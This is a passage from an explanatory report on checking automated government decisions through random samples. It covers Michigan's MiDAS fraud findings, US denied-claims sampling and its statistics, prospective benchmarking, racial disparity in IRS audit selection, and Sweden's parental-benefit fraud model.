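If the first batch is part of the 40,195, the agency reversed only about 74% of the remaining computer-only cases. The 93% figure was accurate for the cases it covered, but those cases were not a random sample. Across all 62,784 cases, the agency reversed roughly 44,000, or 70%.

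Only 4,955 findings from the same period, about 7% of the total, had gone through the appeals process. The Medicare figures do not show how many unappealed denials were wrong, but a later review in Michigan found that most of the unappealed accusations could not be upheld.

Reversing a fraud finding does not show that the person had received the right amount of money. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. That is hard to reconcile with the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which explained the 6,872 reversals made by May 2017 among cases that staff had handled. In 72% of them, the original finding was based on averaged quarterly wages, a practice the US Department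 of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, which employers often did not, so in many of these cases nobody knows whether there was an overpayment.

Some of the other reasons were simpler. In 15% of those reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant, and in 7.5% it already had information that had arrived after its decision. In 5%, the claimant had not been overpaid, so there could be no fraud.

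The 44% figure is the stronger reason to doubt that a human reviewer is enough. An investigator had handled each of those cases, knowing that the computer had flagged the person, and nearly half of the findings were still overturned on review.

### How the lawsuits ended

The Sugar Law Center's case ended in a settlement in February 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to keep its August 2015 rule that staff make every fraud finding, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan also made human review a legal requirement that year, dropped criminal charges against 186 people and began refunding $20.8 million.

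A class action in the state courts, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, lasted until January 2024, when the court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people share the settlement (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), an average of around $6,700 each before any deductions. They are a small part of the nearly 50,000 people with fraud findings from those years, though many of the others had never paid the state anything.

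The *Cahoo* case, against officials and contractors, achieved less. In 2019 the appeals court let it go ahead because the plaintiffs alleged that the state had cut off benefits with no warning or hearing. In 2023 the same court dismissed the claims against the last two officials. The evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped claiming benefits when MiDAS flagged them, and that the state had taken their money months or years after sending notices. No earlier case clearly made that unlawful, so the officials were immune. The court left open whether the notices had violated the Constitution. Two contractors settled for a total of $180,000.

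The lawsuits revealed much of what outsiders know about the system, but they left parts of it unknown. Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that ten years after the launch, a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center said he still did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm. In 2021 more than 30 legislators sponsored a bill to have an independent expert audit the code, but it never got out of committee.

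### How the federal programme samples denials

The US Department of Labor requires every state to take part in Denied Claims Accuracy, a programme that estimates how often states refuse benefits to people who qualify. It covers decisions by both staff and software, so its results do not measure AI accuracy. A companion programme samples payments to look for benefits wrongly paid.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* describes how the programme sorts denials by reason. A monetary denial means that the person had not earned enough or worked long enough to qualify. A separation denial concerns how the job ended, for instance because the person resigned. Nonseparation denials cover all other reasons, including not looking for work, failing to report income, and fraud.

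1. Each week the state makes three lists of its denials, one for each kind. Denials for which the agency never sent a notice belong on the lists too.
2. Software picks cases from each list at regular intervals, beginning at a random point that the department supplies. Each state must check at least 150 denials of each kind a year, or about three a week.
3. An investigator who works for the state, but independently of the staff who made the decision, rereads the file. The investigator also tries to question the claimant, the employers and anyone else with relevant information, such as a doctor or a union.
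4. The investigator decides whether the stated reason for the denial was right, without looking into other possible reasons. If it was wrong, the agency corrects the denial where the law allows.
5. The department weights the results to estimate the rate for all denials.

These results are for the year to June 2023. The last column leaves out wrong denials that the agency or an appeal had corrected before the investigator finished.

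| Kind of denial | Cases checked | All denials | Improper | Improper and still uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary | 7,469 | 1,430,307 | 11.26% (± 0.78) | 9.58% |
| Separation | 7,719 | 1,406,929 | 11.05% (± 0.65) | 9.36% |
| Nonseparation | 7,726 | 3,296,361 | 12.94% (± 0.69) | 10.79% |

The 7,469 checked cases represented 1.43 million monetary denials, of which an estimated 161,000 were improper. Across all three kinds of denial, about 743,000 were improper. The number of people affected is probably lower, because some will have had more than one denial. About five in six of the improper denials were still uncorrected when the investigators finished, though later appeals will have reversed some of them.

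*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, shows how the data can also help find the cause. In Georgia, 35% of monetary denials were improper, and wrong records of past wages accounted for 98% of the errors in such denials. In California, 97% of monetary denials had an error of some kind, but only 26% were improper. In most of the others, the agency had skipped a required second calculation using more recent wages, but the person would not have qualified anyway. Few claimants would complain about this, because they would have to know that the second calculation exists.

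The 2023 rates were still the latest in July 2025, when O'Rourke wrote. The U.S. Department of Labor said in *UIPL 11-24* that it would publish a 2024 report, and in December 2025 it gave states a timetable for finishing the 2025 cases. The programme has approval to continue until August 2028, according to the department's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal* (2026). The improper rate for monetary denials jumped to 17.7% in 2020. The only year missing from the programme's series is 2021, because of the pandemic, when states were handling far more claims than usual.

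### Weights and margins of error

The weights are needed because states check about the same number of cases in a quiet week as in a busy one. Imagine a year with only two weeks. A state issues 200 denials in the first and 1,000 in the second, checks three from each, and finds one wrong denial, in the first week. One in six of the checked cases is wrong, or 17%. But the cases from the busy week each stand for five times as many denials, and none of them was wrong. The department's formula takes this into account:

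estimated rate = sum over all weeks of (week's denials ÷ year's denials) × (share of that week's checked cases that were wrong)

Here that gives (200 ÷ 1,200) × 1/3, or 5.6%. If the wrong denial had turned up in the busy week instead, the estimate would be 28%.

The example also shows how much luck matters in a small sample. The usual way to express this is a margin of error. If investigators check n cases picked purely by chance and find a share p of them wrong, then

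margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval, meaning that if one drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The U.S. Department of Labor's *BAM Denied Claims Accuracy Sample Error Rates Report* is a specimen that shows states what their results will look like. Its "State ZZ" checked 128 monetary denials and has an improper rate of 11.55%. The formula gives

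1.96 × √(0.1155 × 0.8845 ÷ 128) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points. The specimen gives 5.95, because it allows for the weights. When some cases count for much more than others, the estimate depends heavily on a few of them. The 128 weighted cases are about as informative as 111 cases from a simple random sample would be. The true rate in State ZZ could plausibly be anywhere from 5.6% to 17.5%, which is enough to tell the state that it has a problem but not whether the problem is getting worse. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

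The total number of denials hardly affects the margin of error, provided that the sample is a small fraction of them. Checking 7,469 cases gives a margin of about 0.8 percentage points for 1.4 million denials, and would give about the same margin for 14 million. This is why random checks, including random tax audits, are affordable even for very large systems.

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which cases are sampled, and assumes that investigators judge every case correctly. In 2023 they could not interview the claimant in 57% of the monetary cases, 49% of the separation cases and 43% of the others. They completed almost all of these cases anyway, using records and other people's accounts. When the department tested telephone interviews for the companion programme on payments in 1991, investigators in three of the four states found only 60% as much overpaid money by telephone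 as in person, at half the cost. Fewer than 1% of claimant interviews for either programme now take place in person. Nobody has recently run the same comparison for denials, but if investigators miss errors there too, the true error rates are higher than the published ones, and a larger sample would not correct them.

### Rare errors and the rule of three

A sample of 150 works well for an error that affects one denial in ten but badly for rare errors, even when each one does great harm. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include no wrong decision is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, an agency needs roughly 3/p cases.

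| True error rate | Chance that 150 cases include an error | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 29,956 |

Finding one error is easier than measuring the error rate. Estimating an error rate of 1% to within a quarter of a percentage point takes a sample of about 6,100 cases.

The same calculation applies when a sample contains no errors. Under the rule of three, an agency can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than 3 ÷ n, where n is the sample size, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero. After 150 clean cases, up to 2% of denials could still be wrong, or 480 in a state with 24,000 denials.

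The federal results for 2023 put Delaware's improper rate for monetary denials at 0.00%, plus or minus 0.00%, although the state had completed only nine of its 155 sampled cases. The usual formula always gives a margin of zero when the sample contains no errors, however small the sample is. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 33%, and the exact calculation gives 28%, so Delaware could have been wrongly refusing more than a quarter of these applicants. Even that is optimistic, because it treats the nine completed cases as a random selection from the 155, when they may have been the easiest.

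An agency can review fewer cases by sampling separately from the decisions where errors are most likely or most harmful. If it also wants an error rate for all decisions, it has to weight the results, as in the two-week example.

### Could the samples have caught MiDAS?

In principle, many of MiDAS's findings belonged in the sample. The nonseparation list includes denials for unreported income and for fraud, whether or not the claimant read the notice or appealed. Still, the programme could have been running properly without alerting anyone to the problem, for several reasons.

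Fraud findings would have been a small part of the sample. MiDAS and the staff who worked from its flags produced about 37,000 fraud findings a year, and Michigan issued 348,068 nonseparation denials in the year to June 2023. If the number of denials was similar a decade earlier and every fraud finding was on the list from which the sample was drawn, about 16 of the 150 cases checked each year would have been fraud findings. If investigators had judged 11 of those wrong, the overall error rate would have risen by around seven points. Michigan's margin of error for such denials was 4.6 points in 2023, so investigators might have noticed a seven-point rise, or they might have taken it for an unusually bad year.

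Investigators might not have judged so many to be wrong, because the programme asks whether the person was entitled to benefits, not whether they meant to deceive. If someone had forgotten to report a week's wages and the agency charged them with fraud, the investigator could truthfully record that the denial was correct. The results would not have shown the false accusation or the 400% penalty. By the agency's own account, most of the reversed cases were like this.

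The averaged cases would have been more likely to be caught, since investigators are supposed to check wages with the employer. But the department also trains them to judge cases by state law and policy, and averaging was Michigan's practice until the department disallowed it. An investigator who accepted the practice would have accepted its results, much as Australia's Ombudsman accepted the debts that Robodebt calculated. The programme also leaves out temporary federal benefits, such as the emergency payments that followed the 2008 recession, and MiDAS searched claims from those years.

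A separate sample of fraud findings would have avoided most of these difficulties. Suppose the agency had picked 30 of the computer's findings at random in the first month, phoned the people and their employers, and asked whether there was any evidence of intent. If 85% of all findings were unfounded, as in the final review, the estimate from the sample would probably have fallen between 72% and 98%. That range is wide, but anywhere within it, most of the findings would be unfounded.

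### Reserving cases for people to decide

Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose building this kind of check into the introduction of any AI decision tool. In what they call prospective benchmarking, the agency has staff decide a random set of cases in the conventional way and compares the results with the tool's. One of their examples is Insight, software that looks for errors in draft decisions on US disability benefits. The agency could switch it off for a random set of cases and see whether those decisions came out worse. Another is a US financial regulator that uses risk scores to choose whom to investigate. Its staff could fully investigate some cases without seeing the scores.

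The federal sampling programme checks whether denials were correct. A benchmark starts with undecided cases, so it can also catch cases that a tool wrongly leaves alone. Engstrom and Ho knew of no serious attempt to have investigators check the disclosures that the financial regulator's software had *not* flagged. This is another example of the selective-labels problem, which an agency can avoid by reserving cases at random from everyone the tool screens. A British fraud model for benefit advances has a comparison group for a similar reason.

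Engstrom and Ho see further advantages. Fresh results from the reserved cases would show when a tool has gone out of date because people's circumstances or tactics have changed. An agency that cannot see inside a contractor's software could still hold the contractor to a standard. The agency would also keep staff who know how to do the work. Michigan had laid off nearly all of its fraud investigators when it introduced MiDAS, so when the findings started to look wrong, few people were left who knew what a normal fraud case looked like.

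For Engstrom and Ho, the main drawback is that the reserved cases do not get the benefit of the new tool. Reserving cases also takes staff time. If Michigan had reserved 400 of its 37,000 fraud cases a year, staff would have decided about 1% of them by hand, with a margin of error of at most five percentage points. If a tool is faster and more accurate, those 400 people get a slower and worse decision because they were picked at random, which is a fair objection once there is strong evidence that the tool works. But when an agency first introduces a tool, nobody yet knows which group will get the worse decisions, and in Michigan it would have been the 99% whose cases were not reserved.

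A harder objection is that people make mistakes too, so a difference between the tool and the staff does not show which is right. Suppose each is wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

of cases, although they are equally accurate. If they make the same mistakes, they will agree every time and still be wrong in 10% of cases. The second possibility is the more dangerous one, because complete agreement looks like success. Michigan's staff could have worked through 400 cases by hand, averaged the quarterly wages as the agency's practice allowed, and confirmed the computer's results.

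Engstrom and Ho recognise part of this problem. Staff who have worked with a tool may come to look only for what it flags, so Engstrom and Ho suggest using reviewers with long experience from before its introduction. Reviewers may also want the tool to succeed, or to fail, perhaps because they fear for their jobs. Having them work in teams would make it harder to skew the result. These precautions are sensible, but they do not help when the tool and the experienced staff rely on the same bad data or mistaken rule. Detecting those errors requires comparing a sample of decisions, including some on which the tool and the staff agreed, with evidence from outside the agency, such as payslips.

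Open questions include how many cases to reserve, how often to repeat the exercise after the first year, and who decides to withdraw a tool that performs badly. Engstrom and Ho doubt that agencies will do this voluntarily, since agencies have more to gain from announcing that a new system works than from finding out that it does not. They suggest that Congress or the president could require it, or that courts could refuse to uphold decisions from tools that an agency has never benchmarked, though a court can do so only if somebody sues.

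## How random audits exposed racial disparity in US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, had been auditing some tax returns at random for years to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. This gave it random cases much like those Engstrom and Ho recommend. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, including Ho, used these audits to investigate why the IRS audits Black taxpayers so much more often than others (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, 2025).

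Taxpayers know when the IRS audits them, but they cannot see whether it audits some racial groups more often than others. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential so that people cannot adjust their returns to avoid an audit. It also does not record race, so its staff could not have found the disparity by searching its files.

The first hints of racial disparity were geographic. According to Elzayn and colleagues, Bloomquist noted in 2019 that the ten most heavily audited counties were mostly Black and the ten least audited were mostly not. In 2021 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) found an unusually high number of audits of a tax credit for low earners in five southern states, according to its report *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025).

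Elzayn's team used data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014, the 780,000 ordinary audits that followed, and nearly 72,000 random audits of returns from 2010 to 2014. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. That gap is large given that the IRS audited only about 0.54% of all returns. They found similar results for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018.

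### Audits of the earned income tax credit

Most of the gap involved people who claimed the earned income tax credit. It tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers, and the government pays it even to people who owe no tax. In 2014 the maximum was $496 for someone without children and $6,143 for someone with three or more. About a fifth of taxpayers claimed the credit, and the IRS audited 1.45% of them, compared with 0.31% of everyone else.

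The IRS conducts nearly all of these audits by mail and begins about two-thirds of them before paying the refund. In those cases, it holds the refund until the taxpayer shows, for example, that a child lived with them for more than half the year. Taxpayers who do not reply generally lose the credit.

A system called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the claimants the IRS audited for 2014. It combines fixed rules with risk scores, and no examiner reviews its selections before the audit starts. Race is not an input, so the system could not have treated two identical returns differently because the taxpayers were of different races.

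Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but Elzayn and colleagues calculated that this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap. They attributed over 70% of the gap to the IRS auditing Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants, though other ways of dividing up the gap give shares from 32% to 83%. The difference in audit rates was especially large among unmarried men who claimed dependents, at more than four percentage points.

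### Estimating race from names and neighbourhoods

The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood, meaning a census area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They started with the Black share of the population, about 12%, and adjusted it for each clue using Bayes' rule. The calculation is easiest to follow in odds:

odds of being Black = (0.12 ÷ 0.88) × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

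Each ratio shows how many times more common a name or neighbourhood is among Black people than among others. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people, the surname three times and the neighbourhood twice. Multiplying the starting odds by these ratios (0.136 × 2 × 3 × 2) gives odds of about 1.64 that the taxpayer is Black, or a probability of 62%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. That is probably false, since relatives share surnames and often live near one another. To avoid this assumption, the researchers repeated the analysis using only neighbourhoods and still found a gap of 0.70 to 1.74 points.

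### Turning uncertain estimates into bounds

Because a probability of 62% does not establish whether a particular person is Black, the researchers calculated the gap in two ways, one of which should come out too low and the other too high. Counting everyone above 50% as Black would have been simplest, but in their test data it would have missed about a third of Black taxpayers.

Suppose two areas have 1,000 taxpayers each, and a researcher knows only each area's racial make-up and overall audit rate. (The numbers are invented.)

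| | Black taxpayers audited | Other taxpayers audited | Overall audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area A (80% Black) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 4.6% |
| Area B (20% Black) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 2.4% |
| Both areas | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) | 3.5% |

The true gap is 2.6 points. The first method, the probabilistic estimator, counts each taxpayer in Area A as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one, and the reverse in Area B. If b is the probability that a taxpayer is Black, and y is 1 if the IRS audited them and 0 if not, then

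probabilistic gap = (sum of b × y) ÷ (sum of b) − (sum of (1 − b) × y) ÷ (sum of (1 − b))

This gives audit rates of 4.16% and 2.84%, a gap of 1.3 points. The estimated gap is too small because the calculation assigns only 80% of Area A's 46 audits to Black taxpayers, who received 40 of them (87%).

The second method, the linear estimator, fits a straight line to the data and takes its slope:

y = α + β × b + error, where β is the linear gap

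The Black share is 60 percentage points higher in Area A than in Area B, and the audit rate is 2.2 points higher. Extrapolating from 0% to 100% Black gives a racial gap in audit rates of 3.7 points. This estimate is too high because everyone in Area A was one point more likely to be audited than people of the same race in Area B, and the calculation attributes that difference to race.

Elzayn and colleagues proved when the truth lies between the two results. With B as 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else, in a very large sample

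probabilistic gap = true gap − E[Cov(y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)

linear gap = true gap + E[Cov(y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black people more often than non-Black people with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if the IRS audits people with a higher estimated probability more often than others of the same race. When both are positive, as in the example, the probabilistic gap is a lower bound and the linear gap is an upper bound. When both are negative, the bounds swap. If one is positive and the other negative, both methods err in the same direction, so the true gap is not between the two estimates. The proof also requires the probabilities to be accurate, meaning that about 62% of people given a probability of 62% are Black.

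### The check against self-reported race

To test these conditions, the researchers needed taxpayers whose race they knew. North Carolina's public voter register includes the race voters reported when they signed up. Treasury economists matched the register with tax records by name and address, and gave the rest of the team only anonymous results. Both covariances were positive in the roughly 1.6 million matched records, among all taxpayers and among those who claimed the credit.

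Because the researchers knew these taxpayers' race, they could also calculate the gap directly. This table compares the North Carolina figures, weighted to resemble the whole country, with the national bounds.

| | Gap in North Carolina, self-reported race | National lower estimate | National upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 1.28 points | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Claimants of the credit | 2.39 points | 1.95 | 2.89 |
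| Everyone else | 0.27 points | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The method worked for the main findings but not for people who did not claim the credit. For them, the second covariance was too close to zero to tell its sign, and the directly measured gap exceeded the supposed upper bound. Registered voters in one state are not typical of all taxpayers, even after weighting, but Elzayn and colleagues got much the same results when they tested the conditions in six other states.

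### What the random audits added

The bounds show that there was a gap, but not what caused it. If Black claimants underpaid by more than other claimants, a system looking for unpaid tax might rightly audit them more often. Ordinary audits cannot settle this because they reveal unpaid tax only among people the IRS chose to audit (the selective-labels problem).

The random audits came from the IRS's National Research Program. The IRS divides returns into groups, picks returns at random from each, and weights the results to represent all taxpayers. Examiners go through nearly the whole return line by line, whereas an audit by mail usually covers a few items. The IRS did 13,500 to 15,500 of these random audits a year from 2010 to 2014, and they made up about 2% of all audits for 2014.

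Even these examiners miss some unpaid tax, and the IRS makes a large statistical correction for this in its national estimates, according to GAO. Elzayn and colleagues expected these misses to matter little for claimants of the credit, because earlier research had found them mainly among people with very high incomes.

The random audits indicated that Black claimants tended to underpay by more. But among people who had underpaid by similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often. This was true at every level of underpayment, including among people who had not underpaid at all.

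The researchers then used the randomly audited claimants to simulate four other rules for choosing whom to audit. Under each rule, they ranked these claimants and selected the top 1.45%, the share the IRS actually audited. Two rules used the true amounts examiners had found, which no tax authority could know in advance. The other two used predictions made from information the IRS has before an audit. These predictions came from a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees. These audit rates come from the probabilistic estimator, and the linear estimator gives a similar pattern.

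| How claimants are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not simulated |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Largest overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest total underpayment, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Largest total underpayment, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

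Looking for overclaimed credits meant auditing Black claimants more often than others, while looking for all unpaid tax meant auditing them less often.

### How the goal changes who faces an audit

Suppose the IRS can audit two of these five claimants. (They are invented too.)

| Claimant | What is wrong with the return | Overclaimed credits | Other unpaid tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Claimed a niece who lived there for only five months | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
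| Sam | Claimed an unmarried partner's child | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Terry | Hid a large business income | $2,000 | $14,000 | $16,000 |
| Val | Hid a smaller business income | $3,000 | $8,000 | $11,000 |
| Wren | Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the goal is to find overclaimed credits, the IRS audits Robin and Sam and finds $9,000. If the goal is to find all unpaid tax, it audits Terry and Val and finds $27,000. Either way, every audited return has a real error, so an inspector checking them one at a time would see nothing wrong with either goal. But if the kind of mistake Robin and Sam made is more common in one racial group, the first goal leads to more audits of that group.

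The random audits suggest this happened. By the probabilistic estimate, about 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16% of other claimants. Complicated eligibility rules probably contribute to this gap, since someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child often cannot claim that child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. Large hidden business incomes were about twice as common among non-Black claimants. They also involve more money, because an overclaimed credit cannot exceed the maximum credit, while hidden income has no limit.

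A more accurate model would not have removed the disparity. The rule that used the true amounts of overclaimed credits made no prediction errors, but it still selected Black claimants nearly twice as often as others. Accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with the target its designers chose, so they cannot detect a badly chosen target. Elzayn and colleagues cite a similar case in US health care, where researchers traced racial disparities to an algorithm that predicted how much patients would cost instead of how ill they would be.

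It is less certain how far this explains the real system, because the IRS's model is confidential. Some members of the team saw how it works but could not publish the details, and outsiders cannot rerun it with a different goal. The evidence that the model's goal caused the disparity is indirect but fairly strong. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who do not qualify for credits. The simulated rule with that goal produced nearly the same gap as the real selection, and the IRS's audits matched predicted credit overclaims much better than predicted total underpayment.

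### Missing fathers and unanswered letters

The goal of catching overclaimed credits explains only part of the racial gap in audit rates. Selecting claimants by the true amounts they overclaimed produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points, little more than half the actual gap of 1.96. Selecting them by predicted amounts raised the gap to 1.75, so prediction errors probably account for some of the difference.

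One likely source of the disparity is the birth records the IRS uses to check whether a child belongs to the person claiming them. Elzayn and colleagues found that records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were much more likely to lack the father's details. When a father is missing from the record, the IRS can't easily tell him from a man claiming someone else's child. The IRS has since filled many of the gaps with help from the Social Security Administration, but TIGTA reports that fathers' details are still often missing, and more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white ones.

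The IRS may also have drawn wrong conclusions from unanswered letters. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) found that when a taxpayer did not reply, the IRS recorded the audit as having found an error, and that the agency used past audit results to plan new audits. The IRS's own research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. The agency could therefore have kept selecting people who were unlikely to reply, whether or not they qualified for the credit. GAO did not measure how much this added to the racial gap. Michigan's MiDAS system also treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud. GAO also found that regular reviews of the Dependent Database did not test for unintended bias, and that the IRS had not updated some of the risk scores since 2001.

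### What a different goal would cost

Looking for all unpaid tax would require more skilled work. According to Elzayn and colleagues, auditing a claimant with substantial business income takes about $370 of examiners' time, compared with $23 for other claimants. The share of audits involving substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the cost of auditing claimants would rise nearly tenfold unless the IRS did fewer audits.

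The researchers found that the extra unpaid tax detected would far exceed the extra cost. Their figures don't account for appeals or for tax the IRS never collects, so they may overstate the benefit of business audits. The IRS can withhold a wrongly claimed credit, but it has to collect tax on hidden income from someone who may no longer have the money.

Audit rates would still be unequal under the new goal. In the simulation that used predictions, the IRS would have audited other claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants. Whether that is fairer depends on what the audits are for. One reason to focus on protecting the credit is that about a quarter of the money paid out goes to people who do not qualify for it or claim too much. But Congress has not told the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax, so the agency can combine the two goals.

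### What the IRS has done since 2023

Researchers first released the study in January 2023. In a letter to the Senate that May, the IRS acknowledged that it might be auditing Black taxpayers disproportionately, and promised to use estimates of race only to study past audits, not to choose whom to audit. By September, the IRS had confirmed the general findings through its own research. It announced that it would substantially reduce audits by mail of certain tax credits and had changed how its risk scores use information about where children live. It also promised to publish the results of two pilot studies of new selection methods.

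The IRS division that handles most audits of the credit started 86,521 of them in the 2024 fiscal year, 53% fewer than the year before, according to TIGTA. If the IRS cut audits by the same proportion for Black claimants and other claimants, the percentage-point gap between their audit rates fell by about half, but the ratio between the two rates stayed the same.

One pilot tests a machine-learning model that could replace the Dependent Database's rules. The other uses machine learning to select claimants whose business expenses look doubtful. In May 2025 the IRS had no results from either pilot, and TIGTA criticised it for having no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to check the demographics of its audits every year. It had also agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including counting unanswered letters separately, but had completed none of them by January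 2025.

IRS officials told TIGTA that taxpayers with similar levels of non-compliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their background. The 2014 selection did not meet this standard. Finding out whether the new methods meet it requires recent random audits.

### Are the random audits continuing?

It is unclear whether the IRS is still conducting these audits in 2026. A federal law on improper payments effectively requires it to audit some claimants of the credit at random, so it could not easily stop them altogether. But the law does not guarantee a sample of all taxpayers as large as the one Elzayn's team used.

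In September, Bell (2026) reported in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* that the IRS had delayed its latest estimate of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. The IRS uses the random audits in making this estimate, but the delay is weak evidence that the audits have stopped, because the estimates come out years after the returns they describe. For example, GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reviewed an estimate that covered 2014 to 2016.

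Staff cuts are a more direct threat, because line-by-line audits take a lot of examiners' time. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the number of people working on audits and tax collection fell from 27,217 in September 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, and the IRS expects further cuts to its enforcement staff.

The IRS may also be changing how it draws the sample. GAO reported that the agency had piloted an AI method for choosing which returns to include, without fully documenting how it worked. Such a method could make the sample more informative, for instance by including more of the kinds of returns where errors are common. But the IRS can weight the results to represent all taxpayers only if every return has some chance of selection and the agency knows what that chance is. Without full documentation, outsiders cannot check whether either condition is met.

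## Sweden's benefit fraud model

The team that studied US tax audits included Treasury economists with access to government data. In Sweden, journalists asked similar questions about a benefit fraud model, but the agency that ran it refused to answer nearly all of them. The journalists got their answer because a supervisory body had already collected the results of about 6,000 investigations. The agency had opened roughly one in six of these at random.

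Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child. Parents declare on their honour that the child was ill, and the agency does not have the resources to check them all, according to Försäkringskassan's *Felaktiga utbetalningar från tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2019). It has reason to check some of them, because *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), based on a randomised experiment, attributed 22.5% of the benefit's cost to excess use.

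In 2013, the agency introduced a machine-learning system that gave applicants risk scores, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. A high enough score automatically started an investigation. The highest-scoring applicants went to investigators who look for deliberate fraud. Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that these investigators have extensive powers and work in a part of the agency's offices that other staff cannot enter. An investigation could delay payment, and some parents ran out of money for basic needs. The people under investigation did not know that an algorithm had picked them.

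### What the agency refused to disclose

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent its first freedom-of-information request in October 2021 and later worked with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Over three years the reporters sent dozens of requests and went to court twice. *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes the effort. Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom-of-information laws, but the Swedish agency disclosed the least of any agency Lighthouse had approached in nine countries.

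The agency refused to release the model's code or inputs. It also would not say how many people the model had flagged, or whether the model was trained on randomly chosen cases, which would have helped avoid the selective-labels problem. It justified nearly every refusal by saying that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection.

The risk of helping people cheat may justify keeping a model's inputs secret, as with the Dutch tax authority's selection rules, but it is a poor reason to withhold the results of fairness tests. Applicants cannot change their sex or where they were born, and the Swedish agency declined to explain how such results would help anyone cheat. Britain's welfare department has released some fairness results for its own fraud model. When the reporters eventually asked the Swedish agency for figures it had already published in its annual reports, it replied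 that they were confidential.

### How the journalists got the data

Inspectors were the first to find the problem. In 2018 the ISF, an independent body that supervises the agency, tested the model and concluded that it "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency rejected this, saying it was unclear whether the ISF had used accepted ways of testing equal treatment, and kept using the model for another seven years.

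In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal, in a note that reporters later obtained in redacted form. That November, the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) reported that none of the surveyed agencies used AI to make decisions. This could be true even though the model was running, because the model chose whom to investigate and officials made the decisions. An inventory of automated decisions can therefore miss a model that affects thousands of people. The auditors also encouraged the agency to keep introducing checks based on risk profiles in a related parental benefit.

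The reporters came across the ISF's report and asked the ISF for the data behind it. The ISF released the same dataset that the agency had refused to give them. The story appeared on 27 November 2024, and Lighthouse published the data and its analysis so that others could check them.

Requests like these can expose a system that nobody complains about, but what reporters learn depends on which records exist and who holds them. In France and the Netherlands, Lighthouse had obtained working models but never the results of the investigations. In Sweden it had results but no model, so it could show whom the model wrongly flagged but not why. The data came from 2017, and the agency refused to release anything newer, which the reporters had no way to force it to do.

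### What the random cases add

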